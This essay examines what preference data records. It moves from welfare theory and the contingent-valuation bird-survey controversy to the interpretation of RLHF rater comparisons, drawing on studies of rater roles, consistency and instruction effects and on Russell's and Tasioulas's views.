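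It also doesn't help with the father, who was as well informed as anyone could be. Fumagalli mentions self-sacrifice only in a footnote, as one of several contested cases on which defenders of informed preferences can take different positions. The available positions are to count only self-regarding preferences, to count desires within a life as Heathwood does, or to deny that the father made a sacrifice. With either of the first two, an informed total preference no longer measures welfare by itself.

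### Counting one person's interests twice

The problem grows when we add up the preferences of several people. Suppose a clinic has one free place, and either Ana or Ben can have it. It would benefit Ana by 5 units and Ben by 7. Cara isn't ill, and her welfare doesn't depend on who gets the place, but she may have views about who should.

| | Ana gets the place | Ben gets the place |
|---|---|---|
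| Ana's benefit | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's benefit | 0 | 7 |
| Sum of benefits | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of preferences if Cara wants Ana to recover (strength 3) | 8 | 7 |
| Sum of preferences if Cara thinks Ben doesn't deserve it (strength 3) | 5 | 4 |

Ben gets the place if we add up benefits. If we add up total preferences and Cara is concerned for Ana, Ana gets it, because her recovery counts once through her own preference and again through Cara's. Ben also loses if Cara instead disapproves of him, because his recovery then counts once in his favour and once against him. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people get "external" preferences and for this reason objected to counting them.

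Cara may be relieved if Ana recovers. That relief would be a benefit to Cara, so we should include it. Suppose it is worth 1 unit. The sum is then 6 for Ana and 7 for Ben, so Ben should still get the place. But Cara's total preference has a strength of 3, and we can't tell from this number that 1 unit is relief and the other 2 are concern for Ana's own sake.

Harsanyi, whose ethical preferences gave equal weight to everyone's position, proposed excluding "clearly antisocial preferences", such as those that come from envy or malice. This would exclude Cara's disapproval if it is spite, but not if she sincerely believes that people who neglected their health should wait. It also wouldn't exclude her concern for Ana.

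Cara's views are less troubling in a vote. If the clinic asked the whole town how to choose between patients, she would be entitled to one vote like anyone else, and she could properly use it to express an opinion about other people's treatment. The mistake is to treat her opinion as a benefit she would receive.

The example also assumes that we can measure the three people's preferences in the same units. Greaves and Lederman point out that a preference theory starts from a separate ranking for each person, and it isn't obvious how to compare these rankings. Economists who evaluate policies often compare how much people would pay. Greaves and Lederman object that this in effect treats an extra dollar as making the same difference to everyone's welfare, however rich they are. But this method does provide a figure, even for things that nobody can buy.

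### What people said they would pay to save birds

People who never visit a wild coast may still be glad that it exists. Economists call the value these people place on it passive-use value, or non-use value. Since this value can't be inferred from what people buy, economists estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey that describes a programme to protect something and asks people what they would pay for the programme.

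In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. That year a US court ruled that claims for damage to natural resources could include passive-use values if they could be measured reliably. Exxon expected to face a claim based on contingent valuation and hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study the method. The team says that Exxon did not influence which topics it chose or how it studied them.

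Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, report the results. In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls near Atlanta, and 1,205 of them filled in a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl. It explained that birds were dying in ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, and that new regulations could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. It then asked for the most that the household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the covers would save:

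| Birds saved each year | Described as this share of the region's 8.5 million birds | Usable answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The three sets of answers did not differ significantly. The mean works out at 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. The researchers discarded 29% of the questionnaires, mostly because people gave no figure, or wrote zero and explained that they objected to some part of the question.

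A second experiment, on oil spills, showed how much the form of a question can matter. When the researchers asked people to name the most they would pay for centres to deal with spills, 3% named $1,000 or more, but 34% of another group said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000.

Each person in the bird study saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But random assignment should have made the groups similar, so if most people would pay noticeably more to save a hundred times as many birds, the means should have risen with the number of birds. Economists call the absence of such a rise insensitivity to scope.

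### Attitudes expressed in dollars

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argue that people who give such answers are using the dollar scale to express an attitude rather than a preference. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with a degree of favour or disfavour, and unlike a preference, it can concern one thing on its own. People's attitude to a group also tends to follow from their feelings about a typical member. If respondents think of a single bird soaked in oil and report how strongly they feel about it, the number of birds will make little difference to their answers.

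Their evidence includes an earlier study of 37 public issues by Kahneman and Ritov, with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum. One item described the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon and a proposed programme to protect it. Some visitors stated what they would pay for each proposal. Others rated how far they supported it, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. When the researchers ranked the issues by the average answer to each question, the four rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). The payment question seemed to measure much the same thing as the others.

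Mock jurors showed a similar pattern in a study with 899 adults and 28 cases of injury from faulty products. Rankings of the cases by outrage at the company, by how severely it should be punished and by damages in dollars were closely correlated. Jurors aren't buying anything when they set damages, so their dollar figures can't measure consumer demand. But the figures reflected more than outrage, since people awarded more against larger companies without finding their conduct more outrageous.

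The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. People who really would pay more to protect falcons than to fix another problem would probably also rate the falcons as more important, so we should expect similar rankings even if the dollar answers were genuine preferences. It is harder to explain this way why the dollar answers stayed flat as the number of birds changed.

But there are other explanations. In the researchers' early tests, many people had estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team added a sentence to discourage this. If some shoppers still did it, their answers would hardly have changed between versions, because the ponds needed the same netting however many birds it saved. Other shoppers may have cared about the survival of the bird population, which none of the three losses threatened much, and so seen the three programmes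 as nearly the same option. We can't tell from the questionnaire's description which alternatives people were comparing, just as "an apple or a pear" didn't describe the polite guest's choice.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a different objection in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He argued that people who answer questions about nature often judge as citizens rather than consumers, saying what they think their society ought to do instead of what would benefit them. He had asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness. Few wanted to backpack there and many would have enjoyed the skiing, but nearly all thought the plan was wrong. In his view, asking what they would pay to stop it treats an opinion that could be right or wrong as if it were a want with a price.

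Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the standard economist's answer to objections about motives. Economists "do not traffic in motives", and it doesn't matter why people would pay, as long as they really would. Hausman's concept of total preference partly supports this reply. A student who would give up skiing and some money to keep the valley wild has a total preference for keeping it wild, even if her only reason is that building the resort would be wrong.

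However, the surveys became controversial because they were used in claims for damages, which are supposed to reflect what people have lost. Someone who would pay $80 to save the birds because she thinks it is wrong to let them die isn't necessarily $80 worse off if they die. Her answer could be a genuine preference and still be a poor measure of harm to her. If her $80 reflects concern for other people who love the birds, adding it to what they would pay also counts their loss twice, just as including Cara's concern counted Ana's recovery twice.

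Sagoff's account would also explain the flat means, since a citizen may think that oil companies should cover their ponds whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. The means alone therefore can't show whether the shoppers were expressing a feeling, estimating a cost or judging a policy.

### The defence of the surveys

Defenders of contingent valuation mostly blame insensitivity to scope on poor surveys. Carson counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of respondents, and argues that good design and pretesting can generally prevent the problem. He also re-examines Kahneman's often-repeated finding that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. According to Carson, Kahneman's graph shows that they would pay about 50% more.

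Michael Hanemann defended contingent valuation in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994). Kahneman and colleagues list him among the economists who explain the method's odd results by ordinary economics. A household that has just paid to protect salmon has less money left and may feel less need to protect wolves as well, so it may pay less for the two together than the sum of its separate answers. How the question is asked can also affect whether people have a reason to answer truthfully. Someone asked to name the most she would pay may name a low figure in the hope of a bargain, which she can't do when the price is fixed and she can only say yes or no.

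The US government asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) took the criticisms seriously in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. They noted that "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" might have sounded much the same to the shoppers, but they still found the bird result hard to reconcile with rational choice. People may care less about each additional bird, but it would be strange to pay a substantial amount for the first 2,000 and nothing for the next 198,000. The panel also worried that respondents might be expressing public spirit or the "warm glow" of giving.

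Nobody can check the surveys directly because passive-use value has no market price. The panel looked at experiments that compared what people said they would give with what they gave. In one, researchers asked people about contributing to a fund to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers. More people said they would contribute than actually gave when asked for cash, but those who gave contributed about as much as the others had promised.

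Despite these doubts, the panel concluded that the surveys could be reliable enough for courts and officials to use as a starting point in assessing damages. It attached conditions, which Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation*, call an extensive set of guidelines. The panel favoured referendum questions, in which people vote for or against a programme at a stated cost. This format makes the choice more realistic, but it also invites people to answer as citizens. A careful survey may therefore give better evidence of people's total preferences but not of their welfare.

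An answer about money is good evidence of a preference only if the person understood the options as the researcher did, compared the programme with other uses of the money, and would act on the answer. Researchers can test for each of these by asking people afterwards what they thought they were paying for, reminding them of their budgets, varying the size of the programme, and collecting real payments from some of them. The bird study failed one of these tests. That is a strong reason not to read its $80 as the value of 2,000 birds, but it doesn't show that every survey would fail.

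Governments now use contingent valuation widely, and researchers have carried out thousands of studies, but the OECD describes it as a continuing source of controversy. The economist Jerry Hausman (not Daniel Hausman, the preference theorist) co-wrote a well-known critique in 1994 and still called the method "hopeless" in 2012.

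## What raters' comparisons record

The shoppers near Atlanta wrote down dollar figures, and economists still disagree about whether those figures expressed feelings, estimates of cost or views about policy. A rater's mark can be just as hard to interpret. It records which of two answers someone picked when asked a particular question under particular instructions. Early papers called the training method reinforcement learning from human *preferences*, and Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter, still describes engineers as trying to model human preferences. But the formula engineers fit to the marks works the same way whatever the raters had in mind.

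### One formula for tastes, rules and guesses

The usual formula calculates the probability that a rater picks one output over another by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. Engineers start with arbitrary scores and adjust them to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each choice adds minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability. A choice with a predicted probability of 90% adds about 0.11, and one with a predicted probability of 10% adds about 2.30.

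Suppose three companies each ask 100 raters to compare the two answers about wine and painkillers. The first company asks its raters which answer they would rather receive. The second tells its raters to apply guidelines that put caution first. The third gives no guidelines, and its raters try to guess which answer the company would like because they want more work. At each company, 73 raters mark the cautious answer, B, and 27 mark A. The best-fitting difference in scores is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, and the average penalty is 0.58. An engineer who saw only the marks could not tell which company they came from.

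The minority marks also mean different things. At the first company, the 27 people who marked A may like plain speaking. At the second, some may have misread the guidelines, and at the third they may have guessed wrong. The best prediction of another rater's mark is always B, which is wrong 27% of the time. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, attributes this kind of limit to "label noise". That seems a fair description of misread guidelines, but nothing went wrong at the first company. The marks would also look the same if the raters had no lasting differences and each had a 73% chance of picking B on any given day.

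The formula doesn't fit every set of marks. If B scores 1 more than A, and A scores 1 more than a third answer, C, then B scores 2 more than C, and about 88% of raters should pick B over C. If most pick C instead, as they might if they count wins like the car buyer, no set of scores will fit well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the marks roughly follow a single ranking. But raters who apply a rule can follow one as closely as raters who report their tastes.

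Even the score can stand for different things. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) use the same logistic formula with either the reward someone collects during part of a task or their regret, which is how far their decisions fell short of the best ones available. A winning lottery ticket brings a higher reward than a losing one, but buying either may have been a bad decision. Engineers can derive the main method of training language models on comparisons from either quantity, so using that method doesn't commit them to a view about which one raters have in mind.

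### Two designs from 2022

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how early projects described their raters' work. One was OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which trained a language model to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and through them to OpenAI's. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

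The researchers also screened applicants by comparing their judgements with the researchers' own. As a rough rule, they turned away people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts. A 2020 project on summarising text had already taken this approach, aiming for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

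Anthropic took a different approach in its 2022 study, which trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Its researchers deliberately left raters mostly free to "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement about which answers were helpful or harmless, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of answers checked more carefully.

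A rater's choice in the InstructGPT data is best read as an attempt to pick what the researchers would have picked, while one in the Anthropic data is closer to the rater's own judgement about which answer was more helpful or less harmful. Both resemble an examiner's judgement that one essay is a better exam essay than another, rather than a report of what the rater would like to read.

Neither project kept strictly to its approach. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which seems to treat the applicants as having knowledge of their own. It also told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose idea of harm to use. Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne thinks this mixed the researchers' judgements with the raters'.

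### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence* about something, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they can exercise *authority*, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to change the system even if the designers disagree with that decision.

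Evidence and authority can be hard to tell apart, because both give designers a reason to listen to raters they disagree with. If a pharmacist marks an answer about painkillers as wrong, designers should listen because she is likely to know. If a randomly chosen group of citizens decides that a chatbot should not discuss a candidate's private life, designers may have reason to comply because of whom the group represents, whether or not its decision is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater has no such authority, and a group probably has it only if the designers agree to be bound by its decision.

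The roles lead to different ways of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as error and check it against the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Usually treat it as error and follow the majority |
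| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the percentages, since they are the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Settle it by a fair procedure, possibly a majority vote |

If 73 of 100 raters call an answer harmful, a designer who wants raters to extend her own judgement can overrule all 73. On a question of fact, the majority may be much more reliable than any single rater. If each rater is right 60% of the time and judges independently, the majority of five raters is right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. That gain disappears if they all rely on the same mistaken leaflet.

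If the goal is to report what the community thinks, labeling the output "harmful" loses the information that about 73% of the community finds it harmful. If the community has the authority to decide whether the output counts as harmful, a majority vote may be fair, especially if people who lose on one question can win on others. If the same minority loses every time, the designers may need to give its votes more weight.

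Some combinations of roles don't work. Raters cannot have independent authority if the company removes those who disagree with it. They usually can't both extend the designers' judgement and provide independent evidence, because the designers may be wrong about the facts. The exception is when the designers want raters to track the facts. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random.

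Coyne recommends dividing the work by type of question. Designers could train raters to match the designers' taste in tone, ask knowledgeable people about medication doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies. Each type of question would need separate data, and someone would still have to decide how much each should count when the results conflict.

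The three roles describe how designers should treat the marks, which may differ from what raters were doing. A rater hired to extend the company's judgement may answer from personal taste when the guidelines are vague. Coyne thinks that unclear instructions lead raters to answer different questions, and that this may partly explain why they often disagree. This is plausible, but the marks alone can't confirm it.

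A company may also describe its raters as having one role but use them in another. If it selects raters who agree with it and presents their ratings as the public's judgement, it may seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs with people who had no real say.

### Recent practice

In 2025 and 2026, researchers documented several quite different ways of collecting comparisons. The design used by Meta's researchers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* comes close to gathering evidence about people's own views. They collected 233,319 comparisons in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity, and told raters to rely on their own opinion. Raters explained about 44% of their marks in writing, which can help show why they chose an answer.

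Their main concern was which answers people could choose from. In a separate study, they showed 15,000 people in the same five countries sets of four responses, three of which they had selected to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses expressed such similar values that they matched only 41% of people's positions. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all the replies are secular, they can't show this, and the reply they pick will be recorded like any other choice.

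The researchers widened the choice by asking a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values. The share of sets containing a response that expressed traditional values rose from an average of 15% across models to 60%. A comparison only shows how someone ranks the options they were given, so the designer's choice of options influences what the data can show.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they preferred overall, and its instructions avoided suggesting that a more personalised answer was better. People were much less consistent about answers they had marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had marked one answer "much better". This made the data clearer but limited it to strong preferences.

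Many developers also use AI models in place of human raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that models and people can judge long answers quite differently. Some model judges seemed influenced by superficial features, such as an answer's length or the year of a cited source. Ratings from such a judge may be useful for training, but they are not evidence of what people prefer until someone has compared them with people's choices.

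*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on human feedback gave no statistics on rater agreement in their methods sections. To measure agreement themselves, Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

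The psychiatrists agreed poorly. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40, they scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Agreement was worst on responses about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be most dangerous. The differences were also systematic, with average gaps between psychiatrists of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches, which prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture.

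If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a score that neither thinks it deserves. The shared rubric listed what to consider but did not settle how much each consideration should count. The results show that experts who share a rubric can still apply different standards, even when each expert's standard is coherent. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are in the profession.

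### Changing the question

If raters' marks depend on the role they think they have, changing the question should change the marks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin it collects, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

Two sensible standards can disagree about such paths. Suppose one path collects two coins but leads away from the destination, while the other collects none and heads straight there. The first has the better score so far, but the second shows better decisions. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which reflected better decision-making. In another experiment they taught people to use one of the standards before comparing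 paths. The last two columns show how often people's answers matched the standard that the researchers were trying to encourage:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match without the change | Match with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about immediate outcomes | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Asked about decision-making | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Taught people to use the score so far | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
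| Taught people to use the best possible final score | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |

Asking about immediate outcomes made a statistically significant difference of about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge the paths that way. Teaching had significant effects for both standards. In a version of the game that involved chance, with ten people per group, neither new question significantly increased the match between people's answers and its intended standard, but one significantly moved answers towards an unintended standard.

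The results for wording are weaker than they look because the statistical test for the match rates treated each group's more than 400 answers as separate observations, although only nine people gave them. The researchers expect the two standards to differ less when raters compare single chatbot replies, since there is no sequence of decisions to judge. Coyne, writing about chatbots, says researchers still need to test how instructions affect the way raters approach their work.

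The teaching experiment is more informative about what a mark records. Everyone knew the same rules and had the same goal, so the groups' answers differed because they used different standards. The researchers asked one group which path had the higher score so far, and later asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better. Their average answer was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 in the group that learned to use the best possible final score. Many people therefore applied a standard they only partly accepted. Yet the researchers called both sets of answers preferences and fitted the logistic formula to them.

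People may also change their answers without new instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which people answered differently when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should follow. A rater can do this carefully and honestly, but their answer then shows how they want the system to behave, which may not be how they would behave or what they would enjoy.

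### Whether raters have settled preferences

The raters described so far each had some standard, even if it came from someone else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have one. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people seem to answer because they were asked, without having an opinion to report. Others may form an opinion on the spot, and it may depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

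The researchers looked for signs of this in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. People had scored chatbots' responses in conversations for PRISM, and 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100, for PluriHarms. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. But the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a check on a much larger set of pairs with the same similarity threshold, it was about 55%.

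One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% differed by no more than 15.

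The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same exchange with the same model. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Four seemed to result from confusion or inattention, and one from a real but unsettled view.

This classification relies on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could have a preference about the exchange. They thought nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they put all greetings and similar exchanges in the first group. But PRISM's raters were scoring parts of whole conversations, and the same words can be welcome at one point and irritating at another. Two identical replies may therefore be different options for the person rating them, as in the example of the polite guest's apple. And because the researchers selected only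 inconsistent cases, we can't use the 25 to estimate how often raters in general lack preferences.

The most prominent result Ghafouri and colleagues report is that leaving out inconsistent raters changes whether the majority calls a prompt harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They also found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

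But this analysis used a different test of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme does little to predict how the person will rate a prompt.

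Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about money 10. Her ratings don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Another rater reads each request closely and gives half the prompts in each theme 90 and the other half 10. His ratio is about 1, which the researchers would take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet each rater might give the same ratings again if they repeated the task a week later. Leaving out people like the second rater would remove raters who have opinions and pay attention to detail.

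The 18.6% may also combine two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and recorded the majority's view. Compared with groups drawn from everyone, groups of more consistent raters changed the result for 17 prompts, and groups of less consistent raters changed it for 11. If the 18.6% is the sum of the two, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the result for only about 11% of prompts. Some close decisions would change even if engineers left out half the raters at random, so we would need to know how many would before attributing the changes to inconsistency. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

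The repeated ratings are stronger evidence than the 18.6%. They make it hard to assume that every score reflects a settled preference, especially on unfamiliar or morally difficult questions. They are less of a problem when raters compare two answers and one is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences in such cases. An unstable answer can still express a total evaluation in Hausman's sense, since he allows that people may rank things carelessly and change their minds. But an engineer can't rely on a ranking that lasted only a few seconds to predict what people will favour next month.

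Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice and rewording others. They estimate that the repeated items would add 5–10% to the cost. These checks would help identify people who answer at random. As the researchers acknowledge, they would not reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because each may be perfectly consistent. The checks also would not show whether a rater is expressing a personal taste or following a rule. The rater who finds the cautious answer about painkillers evasive, but marks it as better because the guidelines require it, could do so every time and pass every check.

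## Whether the broad concept defends a preferentist reading of feedback

If the rater passes every check, a preferentist could call the mark a preference as settled as anyone could require, but a critic would say the rater has only applied a standard reliably.

### A thin concept and a narrow question

The critic's case comes mainly from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who first apply to training data the charge that a ranking doesn't separate tastes from norms. In rational choice theory, "preference" means only that someone orders one option above another. The ordering could be a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgement, and all three look the same in a dataset. Philosophers call such a concept thin. "Honest", "funny" and "healthy" are thick concepts, because people use them to describe and evaluate a thing at the same time. If we know that a rater marked an answer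 as more honest, and not just that she preferred it, we can guess what she would think of a new answer that contains a flattering lie.

Researchers have asked raters how well a robot achieved its goal, or how well a response followed instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the answers to be goodness-of-a-kind judgements, like the examiner's marks for the two essays. If a rater rates B higher because it is less harmful, her preference for B derives from a standard of harmlessness, and engineers use her rating to teach the system an approximation of that standard. On this view, people who describe the method as alignment with human preferences have misdescribed what they are doing.

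That conclusion rests largely on the wording of the questions, and raters don't always answer the question researchers ask. It also fits some projects better than others. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to match the researchers' judgements, but Meta's researchers told raters to rely on their own opinions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate three things people call preferences. An elicited preference is whatever an alignment technique collects. A welfare preference concerns only the person's own welfare, while an all-things-considered preference also includes moral and social considerations. In their example, researchers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a fair guide to what users would enjoy but are a poor guide to whether users think the model should do it, since nobody asked them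 to consider the writers whose work it copies.

### What a preferentist can say

A preferentist can accept most of this and still defend the name "preference data", because Hausman's total evaluations include norms. If a rater marks B partly because she cares about safety, her preference is still a preference even though it derives from a standard. In the same way, Margaret's preference for strawberry ice cream is a preference even though it derives from the taste.

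This reply also raises a problem for anyone who wants to replace preferences with standards, because standards conflict. If answer A is more informative and answer B more cautious, a list that includes both virtues doesn't settle which answer to favour. Somebody has to decide how to weigh information against caution. A ranking that already reflects such decisions is more useful to an engineer than two separate scores.

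Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own model of how people decide allows for a preferentist reading of feedback. In the model, people first *evaluate* the options by each concept they care about, then *commensurate* the results by combining them into one ranking as far as they can, and finally *decide*. The preferentist can say that the combined ranking is the preference, and that raters report it through their marks.

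The critics would answer that engineers need the separate evaluations too, because people combine them differently in different settings. A rater may let kindness outweigh frankness in a eulogy but not in a medical report. This seems right, and it is a reason to collect more than preferences, but it doesn't show that the marks aren't preferences.

### Russell's preferences over complete futures

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a concept of preference at least as broad as Hausman's. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. Since the futures are complete, they include everything anyone could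 care about. If Bonnie cares about keeping promises, she can rank futures in which she keeps her promises above futures in which she breaks one.

Russell chose the word "preferences" deliberately. In a passage from his book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that talk of "values" makes people think he wants to install a moral code in machines. He means value in the technical sense, which covers how desirable a person finds anything "from pizza to paradise".

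In his proposal, the machine has to satisfy these preferences without being told what they are. Russell models this as an *assistance game* between a person and a machine. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want and revises them as it observes what the person does. Its evidence can include choices, commands, requests, permissions and even social structures. When it interprets the person's behaviour, it can also allow for the possibility that the person is trying to teach it. So on Russell's account, a rater's mark made under guidelines can count as evidence about preferences, whether or not it expresses a preference between the two answers.

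In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) objects to the moral weight that Russell gives to preferences. He reads Russell as assuming that the right thing to do is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall. If so, it could be right to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans wanted to watch. Preferences can also reflect prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression. Tasioulas thinks ethics includes reflection on what our preferences *should* be, so it can't treat them as what ultimately determines value. He acknowledges that Russell's book reaches this question in its last few pages.

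He also doubts that there is always a best option for a machine to find. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no one profession is best for her. In his 2023 lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he traces the problem to Russell's idea of intelligence, which covers choosing the means to an end but not judging whether the end is worth pursuing.

Total preferences escape part of this criticism. A Roman who would enjoy the spectacle but thinks it is wrong can have a total preference against it, and reflection can change what he prefers. But a Roman who has reflected and still wants to watch has a total preference too. When he reflected, he asked whether the killing was wrong, not which outcome he preferred. Including norms in preferences lets people's moral opinions count even when those opinions are mistaken.

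Russell's reply to Gardels about the diversity of human values bears on the same problem. Russell argued that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would respect this diversity, because it would treat people according to their own preferences. He also said that your right to life "trumps" the belief of someone whose religion requires killing you, "every time". Tasioulas would presumably agree about the right to life, but maximising a sum doesn't guarantee it. If each victim lost 1,000 units of utility and each spectator gained 1, then 50,000 spectators would outweigh 40 victims. To protect the victims every time, Russell needs a limit on how much some preferences can count, and that limit has to come from outside the sum.

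In a more modest part of his answer, Russell says that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophic results. On this reading, he is mainly trying to prevent disasters that almost nobody wants, and for that purpose it may not matter whether preferences are the ultimate source of value. It matters more for a chatbot that answers millions of ordinary questions. Russell has also left some of the moral questions open. Cheng reports in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Russell asked at Tasioulas's institute in February 2025 whose preferences AI systems should consider, and whether they should respect preferences that other people have manipulated.

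### Whether a guideline judgement is total

Any rater probably has some preferences, in Russell's sense, about futures in which chatbots give answers like A or B, but it doesn't follow that the rater is using the mark to report them.

A rater who asks which answer better follows the guidelines is making at most a partial evaluation, because she ranks the answers in only one respect. She may not be evaluating them at all, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates preferences, which concern matters of value, from concepts that concern matters of fact, and whether an answer complies with a clear rule is largely a matter of fact. A rater who thinks the guidelines are foolish can see that an answer complies just as easily as the person who wrote them can.

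The preferentist who appeals to Hausman overlooks the difference between a norm that is one of the things a person weighs and a norm that is all the question is about. If the rater asks herself which answer is better, given that caution matters, she may reach a total evaluation that includes the norm. If she only asks which answer is more cautious, she doesn't reach a total evaluation, even if she thinks caution is important. The partial and total rankings will agree if caution is the only thing she considers relevant, but we would have to know that about her first.

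An open question, such as "Which answer do you prefer overall?", makes a total evaluation more likely. But the rater might take "overall" to mean "as an answer to this question", and then her reply would be another goodness-of-a-kind judgement.

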